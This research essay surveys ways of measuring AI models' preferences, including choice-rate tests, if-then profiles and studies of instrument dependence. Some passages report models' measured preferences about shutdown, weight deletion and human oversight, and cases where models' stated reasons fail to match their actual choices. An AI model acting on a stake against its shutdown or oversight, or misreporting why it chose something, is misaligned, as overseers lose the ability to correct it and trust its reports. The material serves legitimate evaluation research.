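A real system may well give a mixed result. Suppose the rate is 0.9 for an ordinary code review, 0.6 for the program described in sentences, 0.4 for the essay in a code block and 0.1 for an ordinary essay. Averaged over the two formats, the rate is 0.5 higher for code reviews than for essays. Averaged over the two tasks, it is 0.3 higher when the text looks like code. The system responds to both task and format, but more strongly to the task.

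This test rules out only the cues that the researcher thought of. The prose description of the program contains no code, but it still contains words like "list" and "duplicate". The researcher cannot remove every cue, because something in the prompt has to indicate that the system is reviewing a program. The best evidence that the shift follows the condition is that the system responds the same way to many different signs of it, including signs that share only what they indicate.

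CheckList, a method for testing language software, already used both kinds of change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), borrowing the idea from software engineering. An invariance test changes something that should make no difference. For example, a program that rates whether a tweet to an airline is positive or negative should give the same rating whichever city the tweet mentions. A directional expectation test changes something that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet shouldn't make the rating more positive. Google's commercial service failed 20.8 percent of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6 percent of those that added a negative phrase.

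A system needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that always picks the long answer passes every invariance test. A system can also be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether BERT, a language model from Google, could tell if two questions were duplicates. Changing a name in the same way in both questions shouldn't affect the verdict, but BERT failed 11.8 percent of these tests. Changing the name in only one question should make the questions different, and BERT failed 35.1 percent of those tests.

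CheckList assumes that the tester knows how the output should change. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions of it for machine translation, hate speech detection and clinical models, and describes such methods as still heavily dependent on human effort. For preferences, some of that effort is unavoidable, because someone must decide which changes give a reason to choose differently. There is also no correct answer about length to compare the system's choices with, so the directional predictions have to come from the hypotheses about why it chooses as it does.

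### Unfamiliar and borderline cases

A researcher can also test the system on code reviews unlike any in its training data, such as a review of a program in an invented language. A system with a conditional desire should still pick "short", because this is still a code review, and so should a system that believes programmers expect short reviews. A system that responds to a cue will pick "short" only if the invented language looks like code. A habit should weaken as the examples get further from the training data, though nobody can say in advance by how much.

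If the system picks "long", it may not have recognised the task. The researcher can check by asking, in a separate conversation, what kind of task the prompt contains. If the system correctly calls it a code review and still picks "long", that is evidence against the conditional desire. Some cases are unclear to everybody, so the researcher should decide beforehand whether, for instance, spreadsheet formulas count as code.

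The condition can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a user says that the next document may be code for review or may be an essay, gives the probability that it is code, and asks the system to set the length of the feedback now. For the system in the earlier calculation about clipped and formal messages, the advantage of a short answer was 8p − 4, where p is the probability of a code review. If the log-odds of choosing "short" are proportional to this advantage, and the rates at the two ends are 0.1 and 0.9, the predictions are:

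| Probability of a code review | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional desire | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Cue (the words "code review") | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A belief about what the user expects would produce much the same rates as the desire. A habit of writing little after code would not change the rates across the row, because no code has appeared yet.

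The probability at which the choice changes is more informative than how smoothly it changes. A gradual rise doesn't prove a desire, because a system could respond to the size of the number without connecting it to code reviews. A sudden jump isn't evidence against a desire either, since at temperature zero a system with that 8p − 4 advantage would switch from always choosing "long" to always choosing "short" as the probability passed one half.

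### If-then profiles

Personality psychologists have had a similar argument about people. Theodore Newcomb's 1929 study recorded how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, according to Mischel's (2004) *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*. Later researchers found similar results for other traits. The most common response was to treat the variation as measurement noise and average it away.

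In 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Wright published a study that tested whether the variation itself repeats. It took place at another summer camp, for children aged 7 to 13 with behaviour problems. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe how it worked:

1. The researchers asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular children, and noted the circumstances they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". These differed mainly in whether the interaction was pleasant and whether it involved an adult or another child.
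2. They chose five situations: another child teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; an adult gave the child time out; another child made friendly contact; and an adult praised the child.
3. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded behaviour such as verbal aggression and whining in each situation.
4. The researchers scored each child relative to the others in the same situation, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
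5. They split each child's encounters into two separate samples and correlated the child's five scores in one with the five scores in the other.

These correlations averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial (kind or helpful) talk. They would have averaged zero if the children's departures from the average had been noise. One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly. Psychologists call such a repeatable pattern an if-then profile (if in situation S, then behaviour B).

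The stability is moderate and varies with the behaviour. When the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations, verbal aggression and compliance were about as stable as before (0.48 and 0.45), but the stability of whining and prosocial talk no longer differed significantly from zero. Each correlation uses at most five points, so a single child's figure isn't very reliable either.

Profiles can be stable even when consistency across situations is low, because consistency measures whether the people who rank high in one situation also rank high in another, while profile stability measures whether each person's own pattern repeats. Suppose one model is brief in both code reviews and essay comments, a second is long-winded in both, a third is brief only in code reviews, and a fourth is brief only in essay comments. The correlation between the two situations is zero, so knowing whether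 a model's code reviews are brief doesn't help us guess whether its essay comments are. But if all four behave the same way next month, we could have predicted each one from its own earlier pattern.

The camp study also bears on the difference between a condition and a cue. Earlier studies had defined situations by places and activities, such as woodworking or the dining hall. Mischel and Shoda point out that even a stable pattern tied to woodworking would be of little use elsewhere, while one tied to criticism can help to predict behaviour wherever criticism occurs. They add that if the researcher picks features that don't matter to the people involved, the pattern will be unstable and meaningless. An apparently erratic AI system may likewise have a stable profile that would appear if the researcher sorted the prompts by how hurried the reader is instead of by topic.

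Scoring each child relative to the others doesn't transfer well to AI systems, because it removes any effect that a situation has on everybody. If every language model writes short code reviews, System A's profile would be flat under this method, although its preference is just as conditional. A researcher studying one system's desires should keep the raw choice rates.

It is also unclear whether language models have profiles as stable as the children's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* that models' scores on personality questionnaires varied more than people's on retesting and depended heavily on how the questions were phrased. But these scores were based on the models' descriptions of themselves, whereas the camp's observers recorded what children did.

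In *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel report that observers used a person's if-then pattern to infer the person's motives. Somebody who is aggressive towards subordinates and friendly to superiors seems to want something different from somebody who does the reverse, even if they are equally aggressive on average. Inferring a motive this way is reasonable for a person, but the pattern alone doesn't establish the motive. System B, for example, has a perfectly stable pattern at temperature zero with no plausible motive behind it.

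### Taking away the reason

Suppose System A keeps code reviews short to save the reader's time. A researcher can remove that reason by adding "I have the whole afternoon, so tell me every detail you notice" to both a code review request and an essay request, then comparing the lengths of the responses. If A was only saving time, or doing what it thought the user expected, its code reviews should now be as long as its essay comments. If A wants short code reviews for their own sake, the request may outweigh that desire, but the reviews should still be shorter than the essay comments. A cue or a habit would also keep them shorter, because neither depends on the reason for being brief. The test can therefore show that the preference depends on a reason, but it can't distinguish a basic desire from a cue or a habit.

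The request has to be mild enough that the rate of short answers can still differ between the two tasks. If the researcher demands every detail in capital letters, that rate may drop to almost zero for both, and the results would not show a desire that is still there.

The request for detail also shows the system what the user wants. To test separately whether A is acting on a belief about the user, the researcher can say that the author has no view on length and that nobody will rate the feedback. The difference between code reviews and essays should then disappear if A was following the user's expectations, but remain if A has a conditional desire, reacts to a cue or has a habit.

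The shift might also remain because the sentence had no effect on the model's belief about the expected length. Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model the order of the options was random didn't remove its order bias, so researchers can't assume that a model will use such information. To check, they can ask in a fresh conversation with the same prompt what length the author expects. If the answer is still "short" for code and "long" for essays, the belief remains. They can also tell the model that this programmer expects long reviews. A system that follows expectations should then write longer ones.

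### Asking the system why

It would be quicker to ask System A why it prefers short code reviews. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well the reasons that models give match their choices. Eight model setups, including versions of GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, made choices such as picking one of two drugs. Each drug had a low, medium or high rating for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula to each model's choices:

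log-odds of choosing the first drug = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is the number of levels by which the first drug beats the second on an attribute, and each β is the weight of that attribute in the model's choices. The inferred driver is the attribute whose product βd most supports the choice the formula predicts.

The formula predicted 80.4 percent of choices on new problems, so the models weren't choosing at random. But the attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0 percent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes were close in importance, occurring in 42.0 percent of the closest quarter of cases and 11.0 percent of the clearest quarter.

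In 314 cases, the attribute a model named as its reason differed from the driver inferred from its past choices. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.0 percent for the named attribute. The models' explanations therefore had some connection to their choices, but past choices were a better guide. Asking the models to score the importance of every attribute, instead of naming one, gave more repeatable answers, but these were hardly any closer to the inferred driver (61.3 percent).

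The choices were artificial and the models fairly small, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the method carries over to code reviews. Suppose A says it keeps its reviews short to save the reader's time. If they stay short for readers with a free afternoon but get longer without the code block, saving time probably isn't why they are short. Models may deny that a cue affected them even when it did, so a denial shouldn't count for much.

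### Asking from another task

While System A comments on an essay, a user can ask it to set the default length for all future code reviews. Like the earlier question about tomorrow's review, this can reveal a temporary desire. It also helps distinguish a desire from a cue, because the conversation contains no code.

A should choose "short" if it has a lasting desire for short code reviews or believes that programmers expect them. If code on the screen triggers the preference, or A has a habit that depends on code being present, A should choose "long", as it does for essays, because there is no code here. A temporary desire can also lead to "long", so that answer doesn't rule out every kind of conditional desire.

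The answer "short" is weaker evidence than it looks, because A's training data probably contained advice that code reviews should be concise, and A may be repeating it. Letting A set a default that controls the length of later reviews is a better test than asking its opinion, but A may still be following the advice. The researcher should also ask about essay defaults during a code review. Answers that depend on the task the question is about fit a lasting preference, while answers that depend on the task in progress fit a cue or a temporary desire.

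### Attaching a cost

A researcher can also make System A give something up for a short review. Suppose A likes to run a program before commenting on it, and choosing a short review now means fewer test runs. If A wants short reviews, its choice rate for "short" should fall gradually as the number of lost runs goes up. The number of lost runs at which the rate reaches 0.5 measures the strength of the preference, and it should be about the same under different wordings. If A is trying to meet the user's expectations, it should also give up some runs, but none once it learns that the user has no expectation. If A is responding to a cue or following a habit, it has no reason to weigh the lost runs. Its rate might stay at 0.9 however many runs it loses, or collapse at any mention of test runs, because the prompt no longer resembles the ones that trigger the short answer.

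The test only works if A cares about what it gives up. A model may ignore a loss that exists only in the prompt, as Gemma 4 ignored the imaginary prizes in Foster's game when it had to answer immediately. The researcher should first check that A avoids losing test runs when nothing else is at stake. A system may also have learned a rule that includes losses, such as "be brief with code unless it means skipping the tests". Its choices would look like a trade-off, and only losses that the rule doesn't cover could distinguish the rule from an actual trade-off.

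### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine an open model's hidden states as well as its answers. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If code review prompts change the hidden states in the same way however they are worded, this suggests that the model represents the task and not just the words.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, ran a test of this kind with instructions. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,920 short stories, once with the question "What topic is this text about?" and once with "What emotion does this text express?" They fitted a map, f, that turns the hidden states from the topic question into those from the emotion question. Then they fitted new maps using three rewordings of the emotion question, and checked how well these maps predicted the hidden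 states for the original emotion question on stories that they had held back. The score was:

R² = 1 − ‖X_B − f(X_A)‖² / ‖X_B − X_A‖²

X_A and X_B are the hidden states for the topic question and the original emotion question. The score is 1 if the map predicts X_B perfectly and 0 if it does no better than leaving X_A unchanged.

The maps fitted on rewordings did almost as well as a map fitted on the original question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, a model that handles images, this was true mainly in the deeper layers. A question's internal effect therefore stayed largely the same when the question was reworded, at least after the early layers. The effect transferred only partly to other texts. A map fitted on the emotional stories worked much less well on passages in various writing styles, although a map fitted on those passages transferred better to the stories.

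This paraphrase test covered only two models, with one pair of questions each, and the questions openly stated the task. To apply the method to brevity, a researcher could fit a map from essay requests to code review requests and test it on the program described in sentences and the essay in a code block. The model's internal change follows the task if the map fits only the described program, and the formatting if it fits only the essay in a code block.

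Even a perfect result would only show that the model registers that it is reviewing code, which it could do without having any preference about length. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced hidden states while a model was running. After one such replacement, LLaVA-OneVision answered "five" instead of "yes" when asked whether there were any people in an image. If a similar replacement made System A's comments on essays shorter, it would show that the internal change affects length, but we would expect that result whether the cause was a desire, a cue or a habit.

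### A desire or a learned rule

Every preference in a language model depends on its training, so coming from training doesn't count against a desire, just as coming from their upbringing doesn't count against a person's desire. The habit explanation is narrower. On this view, A has learned to write few words after code, but it doesn't act to make the review short when that takes something other than writing few words.

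A researcher can test this by breaking the usual link between writing a few lines and producing a short review. Suppose another program triples the length of any review that doesn't begin with the word FINAL, and A knows this. A should write FINAL if it wants the review to be short or thinks the user expects a short one. If it is only following a habit or reacting to a cue, it should write its usual few lines without FINAL. A might also leave out FINAL because it misunderstood the instructions, so the researcher should check that it can explain what the word does.

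A learned rule can be broad enough to pass this test too. Suppose A picks short reviews for programs in invented languages, gives up test runs for them at a steady rate, and finds new ways to get them. On the action-based theory, behaving this way is wanting short reviews, whether or not we call the source a rule. On the pleasure-based theory, A may still lack something that wanting requires, but no pattern of choices could show this.

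The distinction matters in practice when a rule has exceptions that nobody has found. Suppose A's rule is "be brief with code, unless the program has more than 10,000 lines", and the researcher never tried a program with more than 2,000. The rule and the desire predict the same choice in every experiment so far, but they predict different choices for a program with more than 10,000 lines.

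## How much does a measured preference depend on the way of asking?

Most of the experiments so far ask a system to choose between two options. A researcher could also ask System A to rate a short code review from 1 to 10, or to say how many test runs it would give up to get one. Each of these methods is an instrument for measuring preferences. A system that wants short code reviews should choose them, rate them above long ones and give up something to get them. With real language models, different instruments often give different results, and researchers disagree about why.

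### The same outcomes through five instruments

Published studies of what AI models want for themselves contradict each other, but they also used different models, outcomes and instruments. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes were things that might matter to a model if it had interests, such as shutdown, human oversight, repetitive work, the loss of memory between conversations and the deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight models faced every outcome five times through each of five instruments:

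- In a forced choice, the model picks the better of two outcomes.
- In a self-prediction, it says which of two outcomes it is about to pick.
- In a numerical ramp, it plays a game in which the option with the most points also brings the outcome, at a strength given as a number. The score is the strength at which it stops taking the points.
- A verbal ramp is the same game with the strength described in words.
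- An exchange rate question asks how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

These scores come in different units, so Hung rescaled them to give each model the same average and spread on every instrument. The variance then split as follows:

| What the scores vary with | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome, in the same way for all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Outcome and model, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
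| Outcome and instrument, whatever the model | 29.7% |
| Outcome, model and instrument together | 18.6% |
| Repeated runs | 31.1% |

The 2.7 percent comes from differences between models' rankings of the outcomes that hold under every instrument, and the 18.6 percent from differences that appear only under a particular instrument. So 87.6 percent of the variance that distinguishes models changes with the instrument (18.6/(18.6 + 2.7), calculated before rounding). In Hung's simulations of studies where the instrument made no difference, this figure was below 36.5 percent 95 percent of the time and never exceeded 44.2 percent.

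The generalisability coefficient for a model's profile was 0.348 with five instruments and five repeats. With one instrument and one repeat, it would be 0.051, so a new study would reproduce about a twentieth of the variance in the profile. Doubling the repeats would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

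The instruments agree within families. Averaged over all eight models, the rankings from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal ramp. The negative correlation might come from a mistake, because Hung had to write some of the verbal ramp's wording. That wouldn't explain the near-zero correlation with the numerical ramp.

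The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for human oversight, so a different set of instruments would probably reproduce the differences between models. It was 0.769 for accepting criticism, 0.746 for the properties of a successor model, and zero for weight deletion, memory loss, reduced computing power and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. The zeros are awkward because Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of retired models and to ask models about their retirement beforehand. Hung cautions that they show only that the five instruments couldn't distinguish between the models on these outcomes, not that the models are indifferent to them.

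The study has serious limits. The analysis needs a score in every cell, so it excluded three of the eight models, including Claude, whose scored answers to the exchange rate questions were all zero. Hung worked alone during a short research sprint and collected all the answers in 102 minutes. The study used only one deployment context, although Trhlik and colleagues had found that preferences can change with the task around a question.

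Each instrument also had only one set of wordings, so the results can't show whether pricing and choosing differ in general or only these particular questions do. The rescaling may also add to the disagreement. Gemini answered "zero" to 96 percent of the exchange rate questions, and rescaling stretches its few other answers until they vary as much as its choices do. But the headline figure stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 percent when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that fit the verbal ramp poorly, so none of these alone explains it.

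### Preferences that all models share

The figure of 87.6 percent covers only the differences between models. If every model preferred engaging work to repetitive work under every instrument, that preference would be fully stable, but it would count toward the 17.9 percent and not toward the share that distinguishes models.

The same table shows how much a single model's ranking changes with the instrument. About 20.5 percent of the variance is stable across instruments (17.9 + 2.7, summed before rounding), and 48.3 percent changes with the instrument (29.7 + 18.6). Leaving aside differences between repeated runs, about 70 percent of the variance in the ranking therefore depends on the instrument. With five instruments and five repeats, the generalisability coefficient is about 0.65 for a single model's ranking, up from 0.348 for comparisons between models. The instrument effect is still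 large, but a model's ranking of these outcomes is considerably more reproducible than those comparisons suggest.

Models often share preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the ones they chose. In one experiment, which used questions from Quora and similar invented ones, models liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products or making ethical judgments. The median correlation between two models' rankings of question types was about 0.79. For tasks from different industries, the correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6. A study that measured only the differences between models would miss much of this pattern.

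Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had fewer circular preferences. They corrected for the position of the options, which had a large effect in several models. Their experiments are good evidence that models don't choose at random, but every experiment used forced choices, so they can't show that a rating or a price would produce the same rankings.

### Flat answers

Hung borrowed the numerical ramp from *Beyond Mimicry*, in which Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) reported very little coherence in models' preferences. They asked models to pick 1, 2 or 3, which earned that many points, and told them to get as many points as possible. Picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or closer human oversight, at a strength from 0 to 10. One version had no penalty and instead offered free time for picking 2. The study covered eight models and six versions, for 48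 combinations, and each model answered 50 times at every strength.

Only five of the 48 combinations showed what the researchers call meaningful preference coherence, in which choices changed either gradually or at a clear threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the points until the risk of deletion reached 50 percent. Another 17 combinations showed weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

A model that shows no trade-off may still have a preference. Claude Opus 4.1 answered the same way at every strength of shutdown, capability restriction, reduced computing power and free time. The prompt had asked for as many points as possible, so a model that always took them may have been following instructions. It might also care more about points than about any of the penalties, or not care about the penalties at all. Unchanging answers aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Twelve of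 the 26 cases came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were already old at the time.

The label "weak" is also harsh. When deletion was the penalty, GPT-4o's choice rate ranged from 0 to 1 across the strengths, but the researchers still called the trade-off weak because the rate didn't move steadily in one direction. Suppose a model's true rate falls in ten equal steps from 0.9 to 0.1. With 50 answers at each strength, chance alone will reverse at least one step more than four times out of five, so a model with a perfectly smooth trade-off will usually be labeled weak. Mikaelson and colleagues found real differences between models, but their figure of 10.4 percent probably underestimates how often models have coherent preferences.

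A model's measured preferences can also disappear when it is allowed to give a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices and reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair, so all 11 countries got identical scores.

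Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely constructed in response to the way of asking. Perhaps GPT-4o is indifferent and the forced choice turned a trivial lean into a ranking. But it may also have learned that "No preference" is the proper thing to say about human lives, and still lean towards some countries when that answer isn't available. A researcher could test this by offering ten lives in one country against eleven in another, then swapping the numbers. An indifferent model should pick the eleven lives both times. A model that keeps answering "No preference" is declining to compare the countries rather than showing indifference.

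*Mind the Gap* found something similar with the replies "Equal" and "Depends". It ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from general questions and once from choices in specific dilemmas. When models could give these replies to the general questions, and the replies were left out of the rankings, the two rankings agreed much better for many models. The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to 0.7, perhaps because only its stronger leanings were left. But when models could also give these replies in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they gave the replies so often that few choices remained to rank.

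When a question leaves out the condition that a system's preference depends on, the system should answer "it depends." Researchers who discard that answer keep only the cases in which the system had a preference without being told the condition.

### Ratings, choices, prices and prose

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of measuring preferences on 5,144 situations that called for advice or a decision. Models rated prepared responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. The study covered 35 setups, each a particular model with fixed settings. Eighteen of them, mostly models not trained to follow instructions, gave too few usable answers to compare ratings with choices.

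In the other 17 setups, models chose the response they had rated higher more often than chance, at a median rate of about 73 percent. Ten setups met all of the researchers' stricter criteria, including consistent results across four collections of situations. A typical model's ratings therefore only partly predict its choices. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its top rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight comparisons, and then wrote an answer about legal options and safety.

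The researchers also turned each model's ratings, choices and texts into a ranking of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and texts, and 0.43 between ratings and texts. The two lower figures are hard to interpret because they depend on the software used to identify values in the texts. One program found no values in nearly half of the texts, while another found several in almost every text.

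Option order shifted the choices in all 18 setups with enough data to test it, though the largest order effect was only about 16 percentage points. Chetvergov and colleagues ran each prompt once at temperature zero, so their design can't measure how much of the remaining disagreement comes from random variation in sampling.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and picked one of three ways for each character to handle their emotions. Most of the pattern stayed the same when it rated the three ways from 1 to 5 instead. Khan and colleagues had five models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, with the letters in each pair rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Rating the two letters separately instead of comparing them clearly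 changed the average preference on three of six cultural dimensions.

Stated prices seem to depend even more on the way of asking. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models about nine scenarios involving a tax. When the models voted on a tax of $3,000, Claude Haiku said yes every time and GPT-4o mini did so 87 percent of the time. But when they had to name the most they would pay, their median answers were between $575 and $1,650 for Haiku and between $400 and $1,200 for GPT-4o mini, even though the prompt had given them a higher income. A general tendency to say yes could explain the votes. Letting the models reason before answering also multiplied Haiku's price by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

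### Fifty wordings of one question

Disagreement between methods of measuring preferences is hard to interpret unless we know how much the answers vary within one method. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, used only forced choices. They started with "Which of these two names do you prefer?" and had a model paraphrase it to make a set of 50 prompts. Models compared common first names, random numbers and invented city names, with every pair shown in both orders under all 50 wordings.

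The models preferred some random numbers to others, though there is little reason to. Depending on the model, they chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time. They also chose names that were popular for babies born in 2020 over less popular ones about two thirds to three quarters of the time. A model picking at random would choose each option about half the time.

Wording made a real but mostly modest difference. It typically accounted for 1 to 20 percent of the variance in the results, while sampling noise accounted for at least half. Some of the wording effects carried over between topics, so that a prompt that favoured the first-listed name tended to favour the first-listed city too. System C has a wording effect of this kind. (Order had its own effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82 percent of the time.)

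One paraphrase asked, "Regarding these two names, which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash usually picked the alphabetically earlier name, which is a sensible answer if the question is about order rather than preference. For numbers, the same prompt produced an almost perfect ranking, in which only 0.2 percent of comparisons were inconsistent. When the prompt asked which number the model would "personally fancy", a third of the comparisons were inconsistent. A researcher who chose the wording with the most consistent answers would have measured the model's ability to sort instead of its preferences.

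Blumer and colleagues got more consistent preferences by pooling 50 prompt wordings. When they took the majority vote across all 50, about 7 percent of the comparisons between names conflicted with a single ranking, compared with 10 to 28 percent for nearly every prompt on its own. We would expect this if the model had a weak preference that each wording distorted differently.

Khan and colleagues found much larger wording effects with 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for the number of an answer instead of its text, often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation of people's average answers across countries. These shifts count as instability on any sensible list of reasons for an answer to change, since the questions and possible answers stayed the same.

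They also asked the models to judge the application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, and counted the shifts between these roles as instability. That is less convincing. A hiring manager wants to know whether a candidate will stay for years, while an applicant wants to get the job, so they could have reason to judge a letter about long-term plans differently. The role clearly affected the judgments on three of the six dimensions, including long-term against short-term orientation. The shift may be a context effect, but we can't tell from the data because each role had only one description.

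### No preference, or different questions?

On one reading of these results, the answers don't reflect any underlying preference. Each instrument prompts a plausible reply, much as a person might give an opinion on a law they have never heard of. GPT-4o's tendency to choose the midpoint fits this reading, as does the near-zero correlation between forced choices and ramps. *GYROval* cites a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers became closer to random after a correction for the order and labels of the options.

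But the reading is too strong as a general claim. Ratings predicted choices in all 17 setups with usable data, and models had regular preferences even about numbers. In Hung's study, the five instruments that failed on weight deletion agreed quite well about how models differ on human oversight, which would not happen if the answers were random. More plausibly, models have preferences about some things and not others.

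The other reading is that the instruments measure different things. A forced choice measures which of two outcomes a model ranks higher, while a ramp measures whether it will give up points to avoid an outcome, in a game whose stated aim is to get points. A model with one fixed ranking of outcomes could rank shutdown below repetitive work in the forced choice and still take the points every time in the ramp, because it follows the instructions of the game. The ramp results would then not reflect its ranking, and the disagreement would be a sign of poor measurement.

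The instruments may also work, and the preference itself may depend on whether the model is choosing, rating or pricing. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov, 2015) describes this behavior in people. When they choose between two gambles with the same average payoff, they tend to take the one with the better chance of winning, but they ask a higher price for the one with the bigger prize. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), this reversal disappeared when people stated the value of a gamble as a probability instead of an amount of money. The results don't fit noise-based explanations like Blavatskyy's, which imply that the gamble most people choose should also get the higher median valuation.

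Although a reversal like this is systematic, the preference is unstable by the definition used here. Being asked for a price doesn't change what a gamble pays, so it gives no reason to rank the gambles differently. In the game with points, however, the instruction to collect points could be a reason to act differently. So a preference that depends on the instrument may be conditional or unstable, depending on what else is at stake when the instrument is used.

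### Evidence that would decide

The most useful experiment would ask about the same outcomes using several wordings of each type of question. If ten pricing questions all gave one ranking and ten choice questions all gave another, the preference would depend on the task. If the rankings from the pricing questions differed from each other as much as they differed from the choice rankings, there would be no distinct pricing preference, and the differences would reflect sensitivity to the wording of each question.

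Researchers also need to test their methods on outcomes about which a preference is hardly in doubt, such as saving ten lives rather than one. If a method can't recover that ranking, its results on weight deletion deserve little trust. If all the methods agree about the lives but disagree about weight deletion, even with many repeats and several wordings, the simplest explanation is that the model has no settled preference about its weights.

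Changing the unit would test for the kind of preference reversal seen in humans. If a model puts a value on shutdown in points, then in test runs, then in hours of delay, and only the points give an odd ranking, the points are causing it.

A researcher can check which instrument predicts what a model does. Hung planned an instrument in which the model acts on its choice, but didn't get to build it. This would be easy enough for repetitive work. A researcher can let models choose between repetitive and engaging tasks and make them do the work, as Wang and colleagues did, and then see whether the ratings, prices or forced choices had predicted the result. The same test for weight deletion would require someone to delete a model's weights or convince it that they will. For outcomes like that, researchers will have to rely on instruments that have already predicted choices with real consequences.

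## What goes wrong when a consistency evaluation counts every shift alike?

A consistency score measures how often a system gives the same answer across varied prompts. It works well when every prompt has the same correct answer. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia under one phrasing and Sydney under another has made a mistake. But prompts about preferences may pose different choices, so a change of answer can be reasonable, and a single score counts reasonable changes together with arbitrary ones.

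### One score for three systems

A researcher can score each of the three imaginary systems by finding its more frequent choice on each of the sixteen prompts, then counting the pairs of prompts on which that choice is the same. Sixteen prompts make 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. System A picks "short" on four prompts, which form 6 matching pairs, and "long" on twelve, which form 66. So 72 of the 120 pairs match, a score of 60 percent.

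Systems B and C also pick "short" on four prompts and "long" on twelve, so they score 60 percent too, although only System A has a conditional preference about length. The score depends only on how many prompts produce "short", not which ones.

A system that picks "long" for everything scores 100 percent, even if it has never learned to write a short answer. Another system picks "short" in code reviews and casual chat and "long" for essays and travel advice, whatever the wording. It has 28 + 28 = 56 matching pairs, or 47 percent, the lowest possible score with sixteen prompts and two options. Tossing a coin for each prompt would do slightly better on average.

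### Exceptions that count as failures

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and paraphrased each ten times. They measured a model's stated preference as the share of the eleven versions of a question in which it endorsed a principle, and its revealed preference as the share of specific scenarios in which its choice followed that principle.

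A model's deviation is the gap between the share of versions in which it endorses a principle and the share of scenarios in which it follows that principle. If it endorses a principle in 9 of 11 versions and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios, its deviation is |5/10 − 9/11| = 0.318. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Suppose a model endorses a principle in all eleven versions, and the facts in five of the ten scenarios justify an exception. If it makes exactly those five exceptions, its deviation is 0.5, which is worse than either real model's average. If it ignores the facts and applies the principle every time, its deviation is zero. So we need to know which departures the scenarios justified. Gu and colleagues changed several quite different things:

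| Change | First version | Second version | A reason to choose differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A car can swerve and hit one person to save five | It would hit two people | Yes |
| Probability | Swerving will hit two people | Swerving has a 50 percent chance of hitting two people | Yes |
| Other people's choices | $50 for sure, or a 50 percent chance of $100 | Most players recently took the gamble | Doubtful |
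| Gender | Peter chooses between two women | Kate chooses between two men | Depends on the question |
| Framing | 100 of 300 people are saved | 200 of 300 people die | No |

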